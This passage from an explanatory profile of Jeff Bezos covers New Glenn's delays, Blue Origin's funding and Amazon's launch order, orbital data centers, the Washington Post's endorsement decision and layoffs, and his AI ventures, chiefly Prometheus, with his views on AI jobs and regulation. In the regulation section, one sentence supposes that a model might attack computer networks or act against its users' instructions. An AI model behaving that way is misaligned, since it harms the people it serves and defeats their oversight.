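Limp had promised in June that New Glenn would fly again before the end of the year, and Bezos told Fox News in October that he still expected a December flight. In early November Limp told employees that the flight had slipped to January 2027 because bad summer weather and other problems had delayed work to rebuild the pad. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *蓝色起源新格伦火箭复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026), relayed a CNBC report that this was only about ten days later than planned. By the end of the month, Galluccio (2026) reported in *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* that the rocket would fly no earlier than January 22, so the date seems to have slipped again. Even so, eight months would be a fast recovery from losing a rocket and much of its only pad.

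### Outside investors and Amazon's order

A week before the explosion, Bezos confirmed to CNBC that he was considering outside investors, and said that Blue Origin's financial future was finally clear enough to attract them. Investors still backed the company after the accident, and on December 7, 2026, it announced that it had raised more than $10 billion at a valuation of over $140 billion. The investment firm Coatue and Bezos led the round, and Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI joined it, according to GeekRadar's *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (2026). Seattle Flow's *Blue Origin raises over $10B in first outside funding round* reports that Bezos put in $2 billion himself and that Limp expects the company to go public eventually.

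The $10 billion round bought about 7 percent of the company, at a valuation that includes the new money. Bezos contributed $2 billion, so the outside investors' share is closer to 6 percent. The round means that he will pay for less of the expansion himself. After reports of the proposed terms came out in July, Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, suggested that Bezos no longer wanted to put his own money into the business, which was too strong given Bezos's $2 billion.

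Four days before the funding announcement, Amazon had ordered 120 New Glenn launches for its Leo internet satellites, to begin in 2029, on top of 24 it had already booked. Seventy of the new launches are to use the larger version of the rocket, which has never flown. New Glenn flew three times between January 2025 and the explosion. US regulators currently allow up to 12 launches a year from its Florida site, and at 12 a year Amazon's new order alone would take ten years. The regulators are considering raising the limit to 50.

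Bezos has an interest on both sides of this deal. He is Amazon's executive chair and largest shareholder, and he owns most of Blue Origin, so a high price would benefit him at the expense of Amazon's other shareholders. Amazon has reasons to buy from Blue Origin, since SpaceX runs Starlink, Leo's main competitor, and there are few other large rockets. But the two companies did not disclose the price, and Amazon has no written policy for reviewing such deals, so shareholders can't tell whether the price was fair.

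### Data centers in orbit

Blue Origin plans two satellite networks. TeraWave would provide very fast connections to governments and large companies, and Sunrise would consist of data centers in orbit. Putting data centers in space is attractive because a satellite in the right orbit can collect sunlight around the clock, with no clouds in the way.

Orbital data centers don't yet make financial sense by Bezos's own figures. He told CNBC that energy typically makes up less than 15 percent of the total cost of a data center on the ground. Suppose a data center costs $100 million over its lifetime, including $15 million for energy. Free power in orbit would save its owner at most $15 million, so the extra costs of the orbital version must total less than that. If the launch cost $100 million today, the owner would lose $85 million. Bezos says launch costs must fall by a factor of ten, which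 in this example would cut the launch cost to $10 million and leave the owner $5 million ahead.

Although the sunlight is free, that $5 million would still have to pay for the solar panels and the radiators. A satellite can shed heat only by radiating it, because there is no air or water in a vacuum to carry it away. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 900 watts per square meter, counting both sides, so each megawatt of computing needs more than 1,000 square meters of radiator. Technicians also can't easily replace a failed chip in orbit.

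Bezos also expects energy to become a larger part of the total as chips get cheaper, but that would not increase the saving. If everything except energy fell from $85 million to $35 million, energy's share would double to 30 percent, but the saving would still be $15 million. The cost of launch therefore matters most. Google, which has booked a New Glenn for 2029 to launch two experimental satellites, has reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers estimated in 2025 that launch prices would need to fall to about $200 per kilogram, when the cheapest large rockets cost around $1,500. Orbit would compare better if companies could not get enough land or grid connections on the ground at a reasonable price.

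Bezos called Musk's talk of orbital data centers within two or three years "a little ambitious" but declined to give his own date. He said that in the near term companies would need as many data centers on the ground as they could build. In the longer term he wants to make solar cells from lunar dust, and he showed CNBC one that Blue Origin had made from simulated dust. He said that lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes 28 times less energy than lifting it off the Earth, though the difference in gravity alone gives a factor of about 22.

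### Buying and rebuilding the Post

Bezos agreed to buy The Washington Post in August 2013 for $250 million, using his own money rather than Amazon's. The Graham family had controlled the paper for decades, but it was losing advertising, and their company's newspaper division had lost $54 million in 2012. Bezos has said he accepted Donald Graham's asking price without negotiating or examining the books.

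The Post did very well for several years under Bezos. It hired reporters and engineers, sought readers across the country instead of mainly around Washington, and had about three million digital subscriptions at its peak. Martin Baron, the executive editor until 2021, has said that Bezos did not interfere in the news coverage. During his first term, President Trump repeatedly attacked Bezos over the paper. Amazon sued in 2019 after losing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, arguing that Trump's hostility had influenced the decision.

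Bezos told CNBC that he turned the Post around in two years and that it then made a profit for six. The Post is private and publishes no accounts, but the claim is broadly consistent with its announcements and others' reporting. It made a profit in 2016, its third full year under Bezos, and returned to losses in 2022. It reportedly lost $77 million in 2023 and about $100 million in 2024. Bezos said the paper had failed to adapt. Readers' interest in political news also fell after Trump left office in 2021, and the Post had hired for a larger audience than it kept.

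### The endorsement and the opinion pages

On October 25, 2024, 11 days before the presidential election, the Post announced that it would not endorse a candidate. Its opinion staff had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, and the paper's own reporters found that Bezos had made the decision. Within days, more than 250,000 subscribers, about a tenth of the total, canceled their subscriptions.

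In an article in the Post, Bezos argued that endorsements do not change elections but do make a newspaper look biased. He admitted that he should have made the change earlier. Limp had met Trump on the day of the announcement, and Bezos wrote that he had not known about the meeting beforehand and that there had been no deal of any kind. He acknowledged that he was not an ideal owner because his other businesses could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

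In February 2025 Bezos announced that the Post's opinion pages would support "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views to other publications. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned. Bezos defended the policy to CNBC, saying that both principles were founding pillars of America and the reason for much of its success. He was within his rights, since American newspaper owners have long set the views of their editorial pages, but refusing to publish opposing views went further and fits poorly with his earlier concern about appearing biased.

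Critics see both decisions as attempts to placate Trump. They also point to Amazon's $1 million donation to his inauguration and its purchase of a documentary about Melania Trump. Bezos says he had nothing to do with the documentary and that he works with every president. He described Trump to CNBC as "a more mature, more disciplined version of himself" than in the first term. Nobody has produced evidence of a bargain, but Bezos had a motive, because Blue Origin depends on NASA and military contracts and Amazon sells cloud services to the government. He had much the same interests in Trump's first term, though, and supported the paper then.

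### The 2026 layoffs

In February 2026 the Post cut about 30 percent of its staff. It closed its sports section in its existing form, ended its books section and greatly reduced its foreign and local coverage. Journalists had publicly appealed to Bezos before the cuts, and their union said the paper needed another owner if he would no longer invest in its mission. Baron called the day of the cuts one of the darkest in the paper's history and blamed part of the damage on Bezos's "sickening efforts to curry favor" with Trump.

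Bezos told CNBC that the Post had to make a profit because profit measured its relevance, and that if people wouldn't pay for it, the product wasn't good enough. He said he had not chosen which departments to cut and had told managers to "follow the data" except on investigative reporting, which he called the heart of the paper. The Post had just won the Pulitzer Prize for public service for its investigation of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting program.

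Bezos also said that the newsroom was still larger than during Watergate and larger than when he bought the paper. The Watergate comparison is plausible, because the Post expanded considerably in the following decades, but the comparison with his purchase looks wrong. The newsroom had about 580 journalists in 2013 and more than 1,000 at its peak under Bezos. The New York Times reported that the February layoffs removed more than 300 of the roughly 800 remaining journalists, which would leave fewer than 500. Bezos may have been counting different groups of staff, but he gave no figures.

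Profit is a flawed measure of relevance. The exception for investigations is an admission that some of the Post's most important work would fail the test. Many readers also left because of the owner's decision about the endorsement, not because the reporting had got worse. If each of the 250,000 cancelled subscriptions was worth $100 a year, the paper lost $25 million in annual revenue, a quarter of its reported loss for 2024. The cancellations came too late to explain much of that year's loss, but they made a return to profit harder.

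Bezos could easily afford to cover the Post's losses, which at $100 million a year were about a tenth of what he said he was spending on Blue Origin in 2017. He was willing to wait decades for the rocket company because he thinks it will become a very large business, and he told CNBC that he did not want the Post to be a charity.

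## AI investments, Prometheus and public statements on AI

Bezos makes his personal investments through Bezos Expeditions, a private firm he set up in 2005. It publishes no accounts and rarely announces deals, so most public information about its holdings comes from the companies it invests in. These companies usually disclose the total size of a funding round but not how much Bezos contributed.

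### Google and the AI start-ups

Bezos made his best-known investment before the firm existed. In 1998 he put $250,000 into Google, which then had two founders and no revenue. The journalist Ken Auletta reported in his history of Google that Bezos owned about 3.3 million shares when the company went public in 2004. At the offering price of $85, those shares were worth roughly $280 million, more than 1,100 times what he had paid. Bezos has not said how many of the shares he kept.

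Bezos began backing AI start-ups heavily in 2024. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named him among the investors in a $73.6 million round that January. In February he joined a $675 million round for Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, and Bloomberg reported that $100 million of it was his. Later that year he helped lead rounds of $300 million for Skild AI and $400 million for Physical Intelligence, which both develop general-purpose software for controlling robots. The Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026) reports in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* that Bezos also joined the $300 million first round of Periodic Labs, which uses AI and automated laboratories to look for new materials.

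Bezos doesn't manage any of these companies. Prometheus also began as an investment, but he ended up running it.

### The founding and funding of Prometheus

Prometheus started in 2024 at Foresite Labs, a start-up incubator. Its co-founder Vik Bajaj is a physicist and a former executive at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. Bezos became a founding investor late that year. He said in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026) that he became so impressed with the work that he "couldn't sit on the sidelines". The New York Times revealed in November 2025 that he had become co-chief executive, which Fortune (2025) called his most significant operating role since he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive.

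The company, then called Project Prometheus, had $6.2 billion in backing, much of it from Bezos, who sells Amazon shares to pay for his part. On June 11, 2026, it announced another $12 billion from investors including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and Bezos himself. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reported the $41 billion valuation, which implies a value of $29 billion before the new investment.

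Reports differ on the total raised. The two rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but 宇航猿 gives about $14.5 billion, citing Bezos's remarks in November. The June round apparently included some money investors had already committed, so adding the rounds counts that money twice. Sacra reported a $10 billion round in April at a valuation of about $38 billion. That implies a valuation of about $28 billion before the new money, close to the equivalent figure for June, so this was probably the June round before it reached its final size.

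Prometheus spends much of the money on computing power and creating data. It had about 150 employees in June and 250 by November, with offices in San Francisco, London and Zurich. In August it leased about 9,300 square meters of industrial space in West Oakland, California, partly for the heavy-duty electricity supply. Kyle Kosic, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, runs Prometheus's computing infrastructure.

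Bezos told CNBC in June that Prometheus took up "the bulk of my time" and that he also spent a lot of time on Blue Origin and on AI at Amazon. He has not given hours or percentages. He and Bajaj talk several times a day and do not divide the company between them. Blue Origin now comes second, although its slow progress was one of his reasons for stepping down as Amazon's CEO.

### The artificial general engineer

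Prometheus aims to build what it calls an "artificial general engineer", a set of AI tools that would take a physical product from design to manufacture. Bezos has denied that the company is building robots. Its customers would be engineers, and he described the tools to CNBC in May as a very modern version of computer-aided design. In Hoffman (2026), *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, he said that a project that now takes 100 engineers ten years might take ten engineers one year.

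Bezos argues that a large language model can't learn engineering from text alone. He told CNBC that he could read a thousand books about gymnastics and still be a bad gymnast. In November he imagined locking Newton, Einstein, Maxwell and three other great physicists in a room and asking them to build a toaster oven. He thought they would probably have no idea how, because theoretical physics works at a different level of detail from engineering. Bajaj explains more precisely that engineers work with shapes, assemblies, and forces that vary within an object and over time, and that words represent these poorly.

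This argument is stronger about data than about language models. If a language model can write and run a program that calculates the stresses inside a jet engine, it doesn't need a visual model of the engine. But it still needs information about which materials crack and which shapes a factory can make cheaply, and much of that has never been on the internet. Precision casting, for example, still depends on experienced workers who look for cracks in X-ray images, add insulation to part of the mold and try again. Many factories have no digital record of this work.

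Prometheus therefore has to make most of its data, largely by simulation. A conventional simulation divides an object into many small cells and calculates, step by step, how heat, force or fluid passes between them. Just setting one up can take days or weeks. Prometheus uses the results to train neural networks, called surrogate models, that can predict the answer for a new design without running a full simulation.

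Surrogates can save a great deal of computing time. Suppose one full simulation takes ten hours and a surrogate needs 1,000 of them for training, or 10,000 hours of computing. If the trained surrogate takes one second per design, it can check 100,000 designs in another 28 hours. Full simulations of all of them would take a million hours. But surrogates are least reliable for designs unlike those in their training data, which are often the ones an inventor cares about. Engineers still have to run full simulations of the best candidates, then build and test them.

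Prometheus also gets test results from manufacturers that it declined to name to Hoffman. Bezos himself advised companies in November not to share any truly unique data. He and Bajaj say the simulated data reduces their need for manufacturers' secrets. But a simulation contains only the physics that somebody has put into it, so Prometheus will probably still need a lot of real factory data to predict problems such as casting flaws.

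### Results and customers

Bezos and Bajaj made their most specific claims on November 17, 2026, at Semafor's *Silicon Valley & The World* conference in Menlo Park, California. According to 宇航猿, Bezos said that Prometheus's system could design analog chips, radio equipment or valves in 12 hours, work that would normally take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. In calendar time, that would be roughly 365 to 550 times faster. *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026) also reported the claim about chips and radios.

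Prometheus has published almost nothing about these designs, so outside engineers can't judge whether the designs are as good as a human team's or how much help the system needed. The claim also covers only design. Bajaj told CNBC that designing a jet engine is followed by years of building prototypes to prove it works, and then by a very complicated manufacturing process. If those stages took three, five and two years, an instant design would still leave seven years of work. Both men hope to cut the total to one year, which would require simulations that engineers and safety regulators trusted enough to replace most physical tests.

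In another trial, an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter used a single prompt to ask the system to redesign it. The system compared several layouts, including a four-rotor craft and a fixed-wing plane, and chose two rotors turning in opposite directions on one axis, much like the real helicopter. It also calculated blade dimensions for the thin Martian air and asked the engineer questions when the request was unclear. This is a fairly weak test of invention because NASA's design is well documented, and the system could have learned the answer from it.

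Prometheus has nothing on sale yet and has given no release date. Blue Origin is privately testing Prometheus's tools on two projects. A trial at a company that Bezos mostly owns is a sensible way to find faults, but it is poor evidence that independent manufacturers will pay for the tools. One early Prometheus researcher, speaking anonymously, doubted that a single "general engineer" was possible because mechanical, thermal, electrical and chemical engineering differ so much.

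Bezos also wants to own stakes in the businesses that use the tools. Press reports early in 2026 described a plan to raise as much as $100 billion to buy industrial companies. He told CNBC in June that Prometheus might buy "parts of companies" and improve their manufacturing, and in November he said the company would invest in some of its customers. If the tools work, Prometheus could earn far more this way than by selling software. But manufacturers may hesitate to share their methods with a company that could invest in their competitors.

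When an interviewer at the November conference asked whether he would merge Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, Bezos called it "such a funny idea" and said he didn't see it happening "right now". Prometheus already rents some of its computing power from Amazon's AWS, and Bezos says such dealings are at arm's length.

### Statements on AI from 2018 to 2025

Bezos was optimistic about AI long before Prometheus existed. At the George W. Bush Presidential Center in Dallas in April 2018, he said people shouldn't worry about a general AI subjugating or killing everyone, GeekWire reported. He thought general AI was more likely to help people. He was much more worried about autonomous weapons, which he said engineers could build with techniques they already understood, and he suggested an international treaty to control them.

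On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Bezos gave a fuller answer to warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. He considered the debate valid but said that powerful AI was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. People already have many ways to wipe themselves out, and he argued that the most worried critics overlook how AI might help prevent that. This is a fair point about overall risk, but it leaves open how to keep AI from becoming another danger. It is also no reason to build AI quickly rather than carefully, since a safer system could protect people from the other dangers too.

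In the same interview, he called large language models discoveries more than inventions. He said engineers know what an airliner will do because they designed it to do that, whereas the abilities of language models keep surprising the people who build them.

At Italian Tech Week in Turin in October 2025, Bezos called the AI investment boom an "industrial bubble", in which investors struggle to tell good ideas from bad ones and fund both. He said that society keeps the inventions after an industrial bubble bursts, unlike after a purely financial bubble such as the one behind the 2008 banking crisis. As a sign of the excitement, he mentioned that investors were giving billions of dollars to tiny teams without a product. Six weeks later, news broke that Prometheus, which had no product, had $6.2 billion in funding. Goldman (2025) remarked that talk of a bubble didn't seem to bother Bezos.

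Bezos repeated the argument to CNBC in May 2026, adding that the good ideas would "pay for all of the losers". He cited the biotech bubble of the 1990s, when many investors lost money but patients still benefited from the drugs it produced. The gains may offset the losses for society as a whole and for a diversified investor, but not for someone who invested only in the companies that failed.

### Jobs and the plow

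In 2026, Bezos's comments on AI were mostly about work. He told CNBC in May that people who fear AI are "dead wrong" and predicted that it would create a labor shortage. Gioino (2026), in *AI is going to create a labor shortage*, presented this as a bet against doomsday predictions.

Bezos expects AI to raise productivity and make people wealthier, as he says the plow and the steam engine did. Food and housing construction would become cheaper. Some couples could then live on one income, so one partner would stop working, and other people would turn down overtime. Invention would also become cheaper, leading to new products and industries that need workers. Employers would therefore be looking for more people when fewer wanted jobs.

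If prices fell by half, a couple who earn $50,000 each and spend all of it could buy the same things with one salary, provided the partner who kept working also kept the same pay. Whether there would then be a labor shortage depends on how many workers employers still need. If 20 out of every 100 workers chose to leave and employers still wanted 90, there would be ten vacancies, but if AI let employers manage with 60, 20 people who wanted work would be unable to find it. Bezos has not estimated how many workers would leave or how many would still be needed.

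His hopes for Prometheus make the second outcome easier to imagine. If a product needs only a hundredth of the engineering work, companies must develop 100 times as many products to employ the same number of engineers. Bezos does expect a large increase, and predicted in June that cutting the cost of invention to a tenth would create more than ten times as many opportunities. Falling computing costs led to far more programming jobs, but nobody knows whether demand for new valves and engines would grow as fast.

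When CNBC asked Bezos whether the benefits would be shared, he replied that they "can't help but be shared". The steam engine does not fit this claim well. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Workers eventually became much better off, but many who lived through the change died before that happened.

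Bezos has also said little about actual layoffs. When CNBC's interviewer raised Amazon's job cuts, he answered, "Not because of AI." The interviewer added that Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, had blamed AI for layoffs there, and Bezos said he would have to ask Dorsey. Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. That doesn't prove Bezos wrong, since companies cut jobs for many reasons and Amazon employs more than 1.5 million people. But Jassy had told employees in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years, which is hard to reconcile with a coming labor shortage.

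A deeper objection is that earlier machines always left people something to do. The plow and the steam engine replaced muscle, and workers moved to jobs that required skill and judgment. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that workers might instead be replaced as horses were. Horses remained useful through decades of new inventions, until engines could do nearly everything they did. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

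Bezos replies that people will work at a higher level. He compared AI to a bulldozer for someone who has been digging a basement with a shovel, and said that a software engineer's real job is to identify problems and help solve them. But a bulldozer needs a driver, and companies are building AI systems to need less and less human direction. The Mars helicopter trial is a small example, since the system weighed the alternatives itself and asked about the engineer's intentions. His 2023 remark also counts against the comparison with the plow, since plow makers did not discover unexpected new abilities in their plows.

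### Regulation

Bezos accepts some regulation of AI. In the June interview, CNBC asked him about a new essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for more government involvement. Bezos said he was glad to have rules that keep bridges standing, airplanes safe and toxic drugs off the market, and expected similar rules for AI products. But he wanted governments to regulate applications and leave the underlying tools alone. He compared the tools to knives, which some people misuse: "You don't want to accidentally outlaw the knife." In May he had warned against regulating the technology "too early".

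Bezos's approach makes sense where the danger depends on how people use a system. A hospital's diagnostic software and a shop's chatbot can run on the same model and need very different rules. The approach works less well if the model itself is dangerous, for example because it can find ways to attack computer networks or act against its users' instructions. Rules for hospitals wouldn't prevent either danger. His own examples also support regulating the technology itself, since regulators test a drug before anyone may sell it and don't merely punish doctors who misuse it. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for particular uses and additional duties for developers of the most capable general models.

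Bezos spent part of that answer on local opposition to data centers, saying that towns were free to refuse them because plenty of others would say yes. He did not address the possibility of catastrophe, although he had in 2018 and 2023.

Bezos would gain financially if governments and the public accepted his views. He has large stakes in Prometheus, Amazon and Blue Origin, which all hope to profit from AI, and strict rules on powerful models could reduce their value. He made similar arguments in 2018, so Prometheus can't be the reason for his views, but Amazon was already selling AI services then. His interests are also mixed. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking for the government action that Bezos was resisting.
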